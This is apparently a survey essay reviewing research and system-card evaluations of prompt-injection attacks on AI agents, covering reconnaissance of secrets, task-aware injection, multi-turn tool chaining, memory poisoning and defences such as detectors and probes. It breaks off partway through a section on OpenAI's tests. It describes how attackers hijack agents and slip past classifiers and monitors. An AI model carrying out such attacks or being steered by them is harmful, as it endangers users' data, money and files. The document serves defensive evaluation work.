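A yes-or-no question yields the most information, one bit, when both answers are equally likely, because either answer then rules out half the possibilities. If a digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, asking whether it is at least 5 yields one bit, while asking whether it is 7 yields about 0.47 bits on average.

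The paper subtracts a penalty for the risk of being caught from the information the attacker gains. The penalty is *λ* times the sum of the detection probabilities at each turn, where *λ* stands for how much the attacker fears discovery. A cautious attacker will avoid the most revealing questions and ask more harmless-looking ones. In this model, a detector slows the attack even if it never raises an alarm, and the longer conversation gives the defender more to examine.

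Balashov and colleagues ran their experiments on a simulated company assistant modelled on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which had instructions not to disclose confidential material and a classifier meant to catch prompt injection. The attacker knew in general how such systems work but had seen neither the system prompt nor the documents. They report that in one case the attacker recovered an *n*-bit secret with about *n* yes-or-no questions more than 99% of the time. In another, the attacker reconstructed a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy over 20 turns, so freely written answers evidently carried far more than one bit each.

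They propose several layers of defence:

- **Monitoring:** a detector looks for suspicious patterns across the whole series of questions.
- **Access control:** the system labels documents by sensitivity and withholds passages from users without clearance.
- **Marking outside text:** the prompt sets off text from outside sources as data, which reportedly cut attack success from over 50% to under 2%.
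- **Checking answers:** a second model inspects each answer before the user sees it, and in a simulation it flagged 88% of the leaked tokens.

The paper reports that the defences together prevented complete theft of the secret in more than 95% of attempts. It also describes retraining the model on attacks that had worked. Of 50 simulated attacks, 30 succeeded before retraining. Afterwards, the model resisted 25 of those 30, but some new variants succeeded.

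All these figures are better read as illustrations. The paper doesn't name the model under attack, and it refers to an evaluation section and an appendix that it doesn't contain. Its introduction reports that the detector caught 96% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but its results table gives 75% at the same rate. These problems don't affect the mathematics. The paper also doesn't compare an attacker who begins with exploratory questions to one who goes straight for the secret, so it doesn't show how much the exploratory questions helped.

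### The user's task

An attacker who plants text in an email or a web page usually doesn't know what the user will ask the agent to do. Hofer and colleagues compared attacks with and without this knowledge, using a language model as the attacker. In one version, the model received the exact user task and details such as file names. In the other, it had to write a single reusable text that would work whatever the user asked, and it developed this text using 18 pairs of user tasks and malicious goals. They tested both versions on the same 80 pairs.

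| Target model | Attacker model | Success knowing the task | Success without knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 2.8% | 0.4% |

Knowing the agent's task more than tripled the weaker attacker's success rate against Qwen3-4B but made no difference to the stronger attacker's. The stronger attacker's skill seems to have made up for not knowing the task. If so, keeping an agent's work private would be a weak defense, since capable models are widely available.

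This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the task, because the attacker who didn't know it tested each draft on many tasks, which may have led to more robust wording. Some of those practice tasks also appeared in the test. Against GPT-5, the reusable text failed completely on travel bookings, a domain the attacker had never practised on. So against a strong model, the attacker may still need to know what kind of work the agent does, if not the precise request.

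Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, found a much larger effect when knowledge of the task also shaped the attacker's goal. They started from a legitimate task and its correct result, then had a language model propose small changes that would make the result wrong or harmful. For example, if the user wants a recurring payment, the attacker might try to have it scheduled for the wrong day. Attackers in the comparison group had fixed goals unrelated to the task, such as changing the account's password. Each attacker had three attempts per case, using text written in advance. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded against agents in AgentDojo.

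| Model | Unrelated goal | Task-related error | Task-related harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |

The pattern was the same on simpler tasks without an agent, such as answering questions from a document. There, for every model, one attempt to cause an error in the task succeeded more often than three attempts at an unrelated goal. Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist prompt injection, followed 3.2% of the unrelated attacks and 36.7% of those aimed at an error in the task.

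These figures compare attacks with different goals, so they don't show that knowing the task makes an attacker ten times as likely to get what they want. Delaying a payment by a day is much less useful to an attacker than stealing a password. When the change also had to be harmful, the advantage on AgentDojo shrank to between 1 and 8 points. The success checks differed too, since most task-related goals only required the agent to request the wrong action, while for unrelated goals the program checked the state of the simulated environment afterwards. Gong and colleagues say that their results don't establish a gain for an attacker with a fixed objective.

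A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In *METAPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns ordinary tests of agents' abilities into tests of prompt injection. On AppWorld, a simulated set of consumer apps, they found that attacks that altered an action the agent already planned to take generally worked better than attacks that tried to make it take an extra one.

Knowing the task may therefore help an attacker mainly by showing which goals are achievable. An attacker who will accept any damaging outcome can make full use of this knowledge, but one who needs a particular document or password may gain much less.

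### The model behind the agent

Adding the right model's name to the planted text raised the attack's success rate by about 1.6 points in the banking ablation. Knowing the model can matter far more if the attacker tunes the attack to it. Hofer and colleagues took strings of characters that a program had optimised against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested them on seven other models. They used 20 pairs of tasks on which the strings had already worked at least some of the time. Strings made for one task succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B. For reusable strings, the rates were 47.5% and 36.0%. Both types succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the reusable strings reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

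Whether this kind of attack is worth attempting depends largely on the target model's family. Identifying a closed model is of limited use, because the optimisation needs access to the model's internal weights. For example, an attacker who finds that an assistant runs on GPT-5 can mainly conclude that these strings will fail.

### Benchmarks that give the knowledge away

In most tests of prompt injection, the attacker has no need for reconnaissance because it starts with everything it could have found. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, the model that writes the attacks receives the user's task and a complete record of the agent carrying it out normally. It can also receive a description of the defence. Its attacks on undefended agents succeeded between 44% and 50% of the time on three sets of tasks. In Gong and colleagues' study, the attack generator had the user's request, the correct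 next step and descriptions of the agent's tools. Hofer and colleagues withheld the task from one attacker, but it still knew the agent's tools.

Giving the attacker knowledge of the target suits a worst-case test, since a defence that works only against an attacker without that knowledge may fail without warning. Wang and colleagues chose a strong attacker to measure robustness reliably.

A defence against reconnaissance can't improve an agent's score on such a benchmark, because the attacker has the information from the start. The score stays the same if a company hides its agent's tool list or stops the agent from describing its instructions. This may be one reason why Brodt and colleagues found no defences aimed at reconnaissance.

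A few researchers limit what the attacker knows. *ObliInjection* (2025) considers an attacker who controls one of several items that an application will read, such as one product review, and doesn't know the order in which the items will appear. The attacker knows the general nature of the task and uses a language model to invent a stand-in for the user's instruction. In Zang and colleagues' experiment, the attacker without tool descriptions also worked from invented substitutes. An attacker who can't inspect the target will still guess, so a fair measure of reconnaissance should compare what it finds with a good guess.

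### The comparison still missing

The value of reconnaissance also depends on how often it succeeds. Suppose an attacker learns a fact with probability *r*, and knowing it raises the chance of a successful attack from *s*₀ to *s*₁. Trying to learn the fact adds *r*(*s*₁ − *s*₀) to that chance on average, minus whatever the attacker loses by arousing suspicion or acting on a wrong answer. If an agent reveals its tool list half the time and knowing the list adds eight percentage points, the attempt adds four points on average, before subtracting those losses.

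Studies of leakage, such as the 2026 paper *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, measure *r*. A high leak rate doesn't show how much the leaked text helps with a later stage. The experiments above do measure such gains, but for knowledge of names, tools and tasks. Multiplying a leak rate from one system by a gain from another would produce a number with little meaning.

A better experiment would give three attackers the same goal, number of attempts and test of success. The first would start with only public information and reasonable guesses. The second would also start with the tool list, the system prompt or the user's task. The third would have to use some of its attempts to find this information, with the risk that the agent refuses, answers wrongly or alerts a monitor. The difference between the first two attackers' results would measure how much the information helps, and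 the third's result would show how much of that advantage remains when the attacker has to obtain the information itself. Each existing study covers part of this design. Zang and colleagues hold the goal fixed but tell both attackers what the target tool does, and Gong and colleagues leave a fixed goal to future work.

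## Experiments comparing single-turn tests with longer attacks

Single-turn tests give developers false confidence if agents pass them but fail against attackers who work over many turns or tool calls. Most researchers who have compared single-turn attacks with longer ones report that the longer attacks succeed more often. But an attacker with more turns can usually adapt, makes more attempts and often knows a good deal about the target, so a higher success rate doesn't show that length alone was the cause.

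### Five kinds of long attack

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of long-horizon attacks, which unfold over many turns or tool calls and adapt along the way. The benchmark has 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments, including an office workspace and an online shop. One language model plans the attack, another writes the attacker's text and revises it after seeing how the agent responds, and a third judges whether the attack has worked.

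The attacker is the user in intent hijacking and tool chaining, and controls text that the agent reads in the other three types:

- Intent hijacking: the attacker talks the agent into a harmful task over several turns.
- Tool chaining: the attacker breaks a harmful task into tool calls that each look harmless.
- Objective drifting: planted text gradually changes the agent's goal, for example from buying the cheapest product to buying a premium brand.
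- Task injection: planted text in several places leads the agent to carry out a malicious task alongside the user's.
- Memory poisoning: planted text puts false notes into the agent's memory, which affect what it does in a later session.

The table shows how often each type succeeded.

| Type of attack | Qwen-3 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
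| Intent hijacking | 78.1% | 53.3% | 74.0% | 59.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% |
| Tool chaining | 96.3% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 94.6% | 95.9% | 73.3% |
| Objective drifting | 92.2% | 67.4% | 79.2% | 73.7% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| Task injection | 93.1% | 86.8% | 79.9% | 21.5% | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| Memory poisoning | 48.0% | 34.6% | 63.3% | 51.3% | 67.3% | 38.8% |
| Mean | 81.5% | 66.5% | 78.1% | 60.2% | 53.7% | 28.9% |

Jiang and colleagues report an overall figure of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but its results for the five attack types average 60.2%. The average is 69.9% without task injection, the type GPT-5.1 resisted best, so they probably left that type out. Newer models have since replaced all six models tested, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

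The differences between types of attack may last longer. Tool chaining was the most successful type against every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out none of the injected tasks but failed 73.3% of the tool-chaining cases. Jiang and colleagues think its safeguards resist direct persuasion but miss a harmful task that arrives as a series of ordinary requests. Tool chaining also differs from injection in that the attacker is the user, whose requests the agent is supposed to follow.

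Most of these types have no single-turn version to compare with. For tool chaining, Jiang and colleagues provide limited evidence. To check that their tasks were malicious, they confirmed that GPT-5.1, acting as a monitor, consistently refused them. As an agent, GPT-5.1 then completed 94.6% of the tool-chaining tasks. A test made up only of plain requests for these tasks would presumably have missed nearly all of these failures. But a plain request is about the weakest single-turn attack, so the contrast exaggerates what a good single-turn test would miss.

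### One planted message against several

Jiang and colleagues ran a single-turn version of task injection, using a template from AgentDojo that plants one message telling the agent to put the malicious task first. The last column of the table is a calculation, explained below, of what five independent tries with that template would achieve.

| Model | One-shot attack | Long-horizon attack | Five independent one-shot tries (calculated) |
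|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | over 99.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.08% | 21.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 92.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The published percentages are all consistent with a set of 144 cases. If the set was that size, the longer attack raised GPT-5.1's failures from 3 to 31, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 59 to 62. The longer attack had no benefit against Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its benefit evidently depends on the model.

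Extra attempts could explain part of the gain. Jiang and colleagues list turn limits of 7, 20, 15, 5 and 12 without naming the attacks they belong to. The limit for task injection is five if the list follows the order of their results table and fifteen if it follows the order of their abstract. Five is almost certainly right, because their appendix gives a limit of five rounds for this attack, and their chart of success by number of turns shows GPT-4o reaching about 80%, its final result, at five turns.

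If the one-shot attack had five independent tries against GPT-5.1, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − (1 − 0.0208)⁵, or about 10%, less than half the reported 21.5%. With fifteen tries, the chance would be about 27%, which is above the reported rate. Whether repeated tries alone could explain the whole gain therefore depends on which turn limit applies.

For most of the other models, the same calculation gives much higher success rates than the long attack achieved. The formula assumes that every case is equally easy, but a real attack may work almost every time on some cases and never on others, where repeating it gains nothing. If the template worked on GPT-4o every time in 62.5% of cases and never in the rest, five tries would still give 62.5%. The formula is best read as an upper limit on what repeating an attack unchanged can achieve.

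By that standard, five repeats of the template would probably not have reached 21.5% against GPT-5.1. But the 2.08% seems to be based on only three successes, so the true rate could be 6%, and five tries at that rate could give up to 27%.

Each turn in a conversation builds on the ones before, so turns are not independent tries. Earlier turns help the attacker if the agent has already gone along with something, and hurt if they have made it more likely to refuse. In task injection, however, the attacker rewrites its text after a failure and runs the agent on the task again, according to the appendix. What Jiang and colleagues call a long-horizon attack is therefore partly a series of improved retries.

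The long attack also had other advantages. A capable language model wrote its text using information about the user's task, the agent's reasoning and earlier successes. The one-shot text was an old template that developers have had time to train against. Better one-shot texts exist, such as those Gong and colleagues designed to cause errors in the user's own task.

A fairer comparison would give a single planted text the same writer, information and number of rewrites as text spread over several places. Hofer and colleagues came close to this with an attacker that rewrote one text between runs, which succeeded less than 5% of the time against GPT-5. This suggests that spreading the text helps the attacker, but the models, tasks and budgets differed too much to estimate the size of the effect.

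### Harmless calls that add up to harm

One would expect length to matter most in attacks that chain tool calls, since no single call has to look wrong. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 483 such sequences on agents running eight models. In one example, an agent archives a document, deletes the original as a duplicate and later clears out old archives, which destroys the only remaining copy. Most of the sequences are short, with only two or three calls in 85% of them.

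The attacker has the agent's tool descriptions, the data the agent can reach and the starting state of the environment, but not the system prompt. Li and colleagues compare this attacker to a security team testing its own product, or to an insider.

Li and colleagues write the early steps of the attack into the tested agent's conversation history, as though it had already carried them out. The live part of the attack covers only the harmful last step, for which the attacker has up to three turns. The researchers consider the invented history realistic because someone who had taken over an account might be able to forge one. Because the early steps are prewritten, the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would have gone along with the whole sequence from the beginning.

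The attacks succeeded 80.0% of the time on average after one live turn and 91.2% after three. The judge, also a language model, rated fewer than 2% of the attacker's live messages as harmful, so a check on individual messages would have had little to detect.

Li and colleagues also tried a single message with the same harmful goal and no prepared history on 390 of the cases. It succeeded 72.8% of the time, against 95.1% for the full attack. The history and extra turns added 22 percentage points, but a single-turn test would already have shown that these agents were unsafe. Some of the 22 points may come from extra attempts. Across all 483 cases, the second and third live turns added 11 points on average, and with three independent tries at 72.8%, at least one would in theory succeed 98% of the time.

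Two other multi-turn methods succeeded less often than the single message, at 53.2% and 61.5%. These figures are only roughly comparable, because one method generated its own tasks, and the other used a different judge and allowed the agent just one tool call per turn.

### Separating length, adaptation and repetition

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) varied these factors separately. Its benchmark has 22 kinds of attack and 35 scenarios in areas such as finance, customer service and software operations, and conversations average 14.7 turns. A language model plays the user and writes each message after seeing the agent's last reply. The agent's tool calls change a simulated environment, and the main measure is how often the agent does something the scenario's rules prohibit.

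In eight kinds of attack, the attacker sees only the agent's replies. In another eight it also has information about tool calls, and in six it sees part of the environment's state. The model that plays the user can also receive facts about the scenario, such as the user's role and whether a manager has approved a request.

The table gives results for six of the thirteen models tested, with the attack stopped after one turn, run at full length without adaptation, and run at full length with adaptation. Without adaptation, the attacker couldn't see the agent's previous reply.

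| Model | One turn | Full length, no adaptation | Full length, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 25% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 37% | 58% |

Stopping the attacks after one turn lowered the failure rate for every model. But only three of the 22 kinds of attack are meant to work in one step, and many of the others deliberately open with a legitimate request. The one-turn runs therefore mostly test how the agent responds to the opening of a longer attack, and the result is not a comparison of short attacks with long ones.

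The effect of adaptation is easier to interpret because the attacker pursued the same goals at full length in both versions. GPT-4o failed roughly twice as often when the attacker reacted to its replies. A good part of the apparent effect of length therefore seems to come from the feedback that a longer conversation gives the attacker.

Asif and colleagues also ran the same combinations of scenario and attack up to ten times. GPT-4o failed 23% of them in one run and 51% at least once in ten runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate rose from 3% to 11%. Both ten-run rates are far below the 93% and 26% expected from independent tries on equally easy cases, so blind repetition helped less than that calculation predicts. Even so, a single run of each combination missed almost three quarters of the weak points that ten runs found in GPT-5.6 Sol, the safest model in the test.

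Asif and colleagues conclude that short tests would miss many failures, but the 16 conversations they base this on are probably not typical. All 16 ended in an unsafe action, but none failed in the first four turns, and it took eleven turns for half to fail. In their results by conversation length, GPT-4o reached half its final failure rate within four turns.

### How budgets and judges change the results

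Differences in how long attackers can keep trying and how success is scored can reverse a comparison. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed this for five published methods of attacking chatbots over several turns. Each method had its own rules about how often the attacker could retry and who judged success. Zhang and colleagues first let the attackers use up to 50 exchanges, then limited them all to ten and did not let them start over. Against GPT-4o, one method's success rate fell from 64.8% to 30.8%, while another's rose slightly.

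The choice of judge mattered even more. One method had a success rate of 86.8% according to its own judge, but 17.6% when three judges had to agree. When both budget and judging were controlled, the method that had ranked fourth of five against GPT-4o came first.

These results come from chatbots, but the studies of agents have the same weaknesses. In AgentLAB, tool chaining had the highest success rates and also the highest turn limit, 20. GPT-5.1 planned attacks, judged them and was one of the targets. GPT-4.1 had the same three roles in STAC. Li and colleagues list human checks and a judge from a different model family as important next steps. Asif and colleagues relied more on records of what the agent did, and found that judging by its final reply alone would have missed 22% of the unsafe outcomes.

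Results for the same model vary widely between benchmarks. GPT-4o failed 94.1% of AgentLAB's tool-chaining cases and 28% of the corresponding group of cases in BLINDSPOT. Llama-3.3-70B failed 94.0% of the cases in STAC and 9% of the same BLINDSPOT group. The benchmarks use different tasks, attackers and definitions of failure, so a multi-turn result from one isn't comparable to a single-turn result from another.

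Extra attempts may also explain some of the largest reported gains. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that attacks on chatbots succeeded 35% of the time in one turn and 86% over five. Five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. The conversation may still have helped, since blind repetition usually succeeds less often than this calculation predicts, but the two figures alone aren't enough to establish that.

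Other comparisons limit the number of attempts or the extra budget that longer attacks get. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt per case and still found that conversations exposed more weaknesses in chatbots than single prompts did, although a separate program wrote the single prompts, which may have been weaker. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), one AI agent learned to attack another, and its success rate on the hardest tasks peaked at 73.1% with one turn and a larger text allowance, and at 77.4% with up to three turns.

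### Replaying attacks that people wrote

Language models wrote the attacks in most of these studies. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) instead used 4,371 attempts from a public contest in which people tried to make a banking agent send money where its rules didn't allow. Uchibeke replayed each attempt on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, once with only the attacker's final message and once with the whole series of messages. This comparison is cleaner than the others in one respect, because the final message is the same in both versions.

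For most families of attack, the earlier messages made no difference. The advantage of full conversations came almost entirely from one group of 103 attempts that used forged receipts. These produced 111 of the 113 successes with full conversations at one of the contest's levels. An average success rate would therefore hide the fact that earlier messages can be decisive for a particular attack even if they don't help most others.

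The replays probably understate what a persistent attacker could do, because the messages were fixed and the attacker couldn't respond to what a new model said. The experiment also covers only payments. At the three levels that allowed payments only to approved recipients, the models sent money to someone else in just 140 of 76,842 tests.

Uchibeke works for a company that makes a tool for authorising agents' actions, and tested that tool on the same attacks. The tool checks each payment against fixed rules before it goes through, and no forbidden transfer got past it in 69,297 tests. The check doesn't require any information about the conversation, because the recipient alone shows that the payment breaks the rules. It would be less useful against the sequences in STAC, where even the last call can look routine when viewed without the earlier steps.

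### Defences built for single inputs

Jiang and colleagues tested four simple defences and got mixed results, though they concluded that defences designed for one-shot attacks are hard to adapt to longer ones. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut intent hijacking against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 27.2% to 6.9%, but tool chaining only from 73.3% to 57.9%. Against GPT-5.1, a classifier for harmful messages barely reduced intent hijacking, from 59.8% to 55.4%, but roughly halved tool chaining, from 94.6% to 48.6%.

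Against attacks through planted text, repeating the user's request at every round helped some models but not others. A detector that looks for instructions in tool output did much better. It cut the success rate of task injection from 79.9% to 12.7% against GPT-4o and from 93.1% to 6.9% against Qwen-3, apparently because the planted pieces still looked enough like instructions for the detector to recognise them. It was much weaker against memory poisoning, where it cut the success rate against GPT-5.1 from 51.3% to 38.5%.

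Jiang and colleagues don't report how the defences performed against the one-shot template, so these experiments don't show that the defences work less well against long attacks. Jiang and colleagues also don't say whether the attacker could revise its text in response to the detector. If it couldn't, the low figures may be too optimistic.

Li and colleagues give clearer evidence that a short test can mislead. They added a prompt that told GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each tool call. After one live turn, the attack's success rate was 58.6% with the prompt and 87.4% without it. After three turns, the rates were 86.7% and 93.4%. The reduction therefore shrank from about 29 percentage points to about 7. A defence that drew on records of earlier attacks worked better, but the attack's success rate after three turns was still 78.1%.

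### What repeated single-turn tests would catch

Repeating a single-turn test can catch agents that give in to an input only some of the time, but a tester needs about 143 independent tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 2.08% of the time. Letting the attacker rewrite the input between tries would find more failures, and the results on adaptation in BLINDSPOT suggest that this may matter as much as making the attack longer. Single-turn testing with both repetition and rewriting would probably catch a good share of the failures reported in studies of long attacks, including many of those in STAC, where one message was often enough.

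Repeating a single-turn test can't reveal a weakness that its input doesn't trigger. If an attack has no chance of success in one turn, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ, which is zero however large *n* is. This happens when the harm comes from a combination of several requests and the test contains only one of them. It also happens with memory poisoning, where planted text causes harm in a later session that the test doesn't include.

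Single-turn tests also count a refusal as a success for the defence, even if the agent would have complied later in the conversation. Repeating the opening request in new conversations wouldn't reveal this. Asif and colleagues measured how often agents that first refused a prohibited request later carried it out under continued pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of such conversations, GPT-4o in 27% and Mistral Large 3 in 60%.

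Some failures depend on what has changed since the conversation began, such as a manager's approval expiring or an earlier action making a later one unsafe. When Asif and colleagues removed the lasting changes that tool calls make to the environment, GPT-4o's failure rate fell from 22% to 15%. A test can include such situations without a long conversation by starting the agent in the middle of one, as STAC does with its prepared histories. But the test's designer has to think of the situation beforehand, whereas an adaptive attacker may come across it during the attack.

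### What these studies say about reconnaissance

None of these comparisons isolates the value of reconnaissance. The experiments measure the benefit of reacting to the agent's replies, which includes both discovering facts about the target and trying a new argument after a refusal. Some of the attackers also start with information that a real attacker might have to find. In STAC's simulated environments, the attacker already knows what data the agent can reach, and in AgentLAB's task injection, it knows which tools the user's request will require.

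Li and colleagues come closest in a smaller experiment with real tools for handling files and browsing the web. The attacker received only descriptions of the tools and had to discover the rest through tool calls. Its success rate against GPT-4.1 was 35.5%, compared with 93.4% in the simulated environments, where it knew everything from the start. Li and colleagues treat the difference as a measure of how much the missing knowledge matters, but it can't all be attributed to knowledge because the tasks and tools also changed.

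In the same experiment, an attacker that improvised, without a plan tested on the real tools beforehand, succeeded on 12.5% of 32 tasks. Li and colleagues present this as a comparison on matched tasks, but their appendix shows that the prepared attacker's 35.5% comes from 139 scenarios, and that the improvising attacker reached 21.1% on a wider set of 356 tasks. The prepared attacker also had messages written in advance to lead the agent along. Planning and rehearsal probably helped, but it is unclear how much.

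Knowing more about a target doesn't always help the attacker. When Li and colleagues gave the attacker the exact wording of the defensive prompt, its success rate fell by 7 to 10 points, because it began arguing with the defence and made the agent more suspicious. The experiments on what attackers gain from knowledge also found that the benefit depended heavily on the kind of information and how the attacker used it.

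In one type of attack in BLINDSPOT, the user first probes what the agent can do, but Asif and colleagues don't report a separate success rate for it. Uchibeke's collection has 102 attempts classed as reconnaissance. Its main measure is whether money reached a forbidden recipient, so an attacker who only learned whom the agent could pay would count as having failed, even if that information shaped a later attempt.

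## What developers and government institutes test

Developers who release a large model usually publish a system card, a report on how they tested it and what they found. Their prompt injection tests allow up to 200 tries per case, and some of the attackers are programs trained to find weaknesses. If developers tried only one fixed text per case, the experiments on longer attacks would cast doubt on most published claims about safety from prompt injection. Even the current tests rarely, if ever, include an attack whose later stages depend on what the attacker learned in earlier ones.

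The figures below come mainly from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both published in September. Both companies released successors with new system cards in November, so the rates describe slightly older models. The new cards are OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and the Anthropic card that Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

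### New attacks and repeated tries

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was early to argue against fixed tests. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes work published in January 2025, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. "Agent hijacking" is CAISI's term for indirect prompt injection against an agent.

CAISI's staff tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models that best resisted such attacks in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace. On other tasks from that workspace, which they had kept back for the test, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The old test could not show that the model's learned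 resistance to known attacks gave little protection against new ones.

The new attacks also worked in the simulated bank, travel service and team chat, although nobody had designed them for those environments. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the environment. However, the attackers in these tests knew which model they faced and could practise on it.

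In a separate experiment, CAISI's staff repeated attacks with five malicious goals 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. They advise against relying on averages because the goals varied in severity, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was both damaging and often successful.

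CAISI has since found that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were easier to hijack than leading American ones. It has also asked for examples and recommendations on securing agents, according to MeriTalk.

### From competition to benchmark

Competitions bring in more attackers than an institute can employ. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. CAISI's summary reports large differences in attack success between models, which did not consistently follow the models' capability, but it doesn't give a rate for each model.

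Researchers then tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on a robust model often worked on weaker ones, while the reverse was much less common. Some families of attack worked across many models and scenarios, so an attacker who has one of these has less need to find out which model an agent uses.

Gray Swan turns attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, with the UK and US institutes and several developers as partners. The version in Anthropic's card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, selected because they worked on many models. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing private data, destroying files or sending money. They succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases on the first attempt and in 1.0% within 15 attempts. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most of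 the rest were between 24% and 53%.

Because this test is fixed, it becomes outdated. According to The Decoder, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0% when Anthropic released the model. In the September card, the rate is 4.8%. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks in the meantime. Some requests in the September runs also went to an older model, but Anthropic found that this did not make attacks on the benchmark more successful, so the added scenarios and attacks probably explain most of the increase.

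### An attacker trained on the test

Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give "a false sense of security", so its coding tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it on the same scenarios against new models without retraining it, making 200 attempts per scenario.

In 2026 Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models using extended thinking (written reasoning before they act). The number of scenarios broken at least once is in brackets. The last column shows results with the addition of probes, which check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

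| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

With the same scenarios and number of attempts, Opus 5 looked safer than either Fable model against the older attacker but least safe against the newer one. This matches CAISI's 2025 finding on much older models that a low attack success rate may mean only that the attacker is out of date.

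The probes cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters but protected only two more scenarios from a persistent attacker. The second result matters more if a real attacker could try 200 times without anyone noticing, and the first matters more if not.

Fable 5.1's figures also depend on a safeguard against a different danger. When a classifier flags a request as possibly containing dangerous cybersecurity content, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test with the newer attacker. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. That doesn't prove it would have resisted the rest, because it answered only the requests that the classifier hadn't flagged. The combined figure for both models is the relevant one for users, because products use the same arrangement.

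Anthropic's results for agents that operate a computer through its screen look much better. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, its card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave an attack success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of cases in the September test. In that test, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of the 14 cases and in only two of 2,800 attempts. The improvement may be real, but the card reports the stronger version of Shade only for coding, where it changed the results completely.

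For browser agents, Anthropic collected attacks that had worked on the older Claude Opus 4.7 and replayed them in 110 test environments, ten times each. The attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. None succeeded with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. These attacks were again fixed, so the result doesn't show how often an attacker who could adapt to auto mode would succeed.

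### Attacks over several turns

OpenAI tests Astra against attackers who adapt from turn to turn, but the published results of this kind concern jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user. Automated attackers change their approach based on the model's answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. OpenAI did not use these attackers in training and reports that Astra did better than earlier models.

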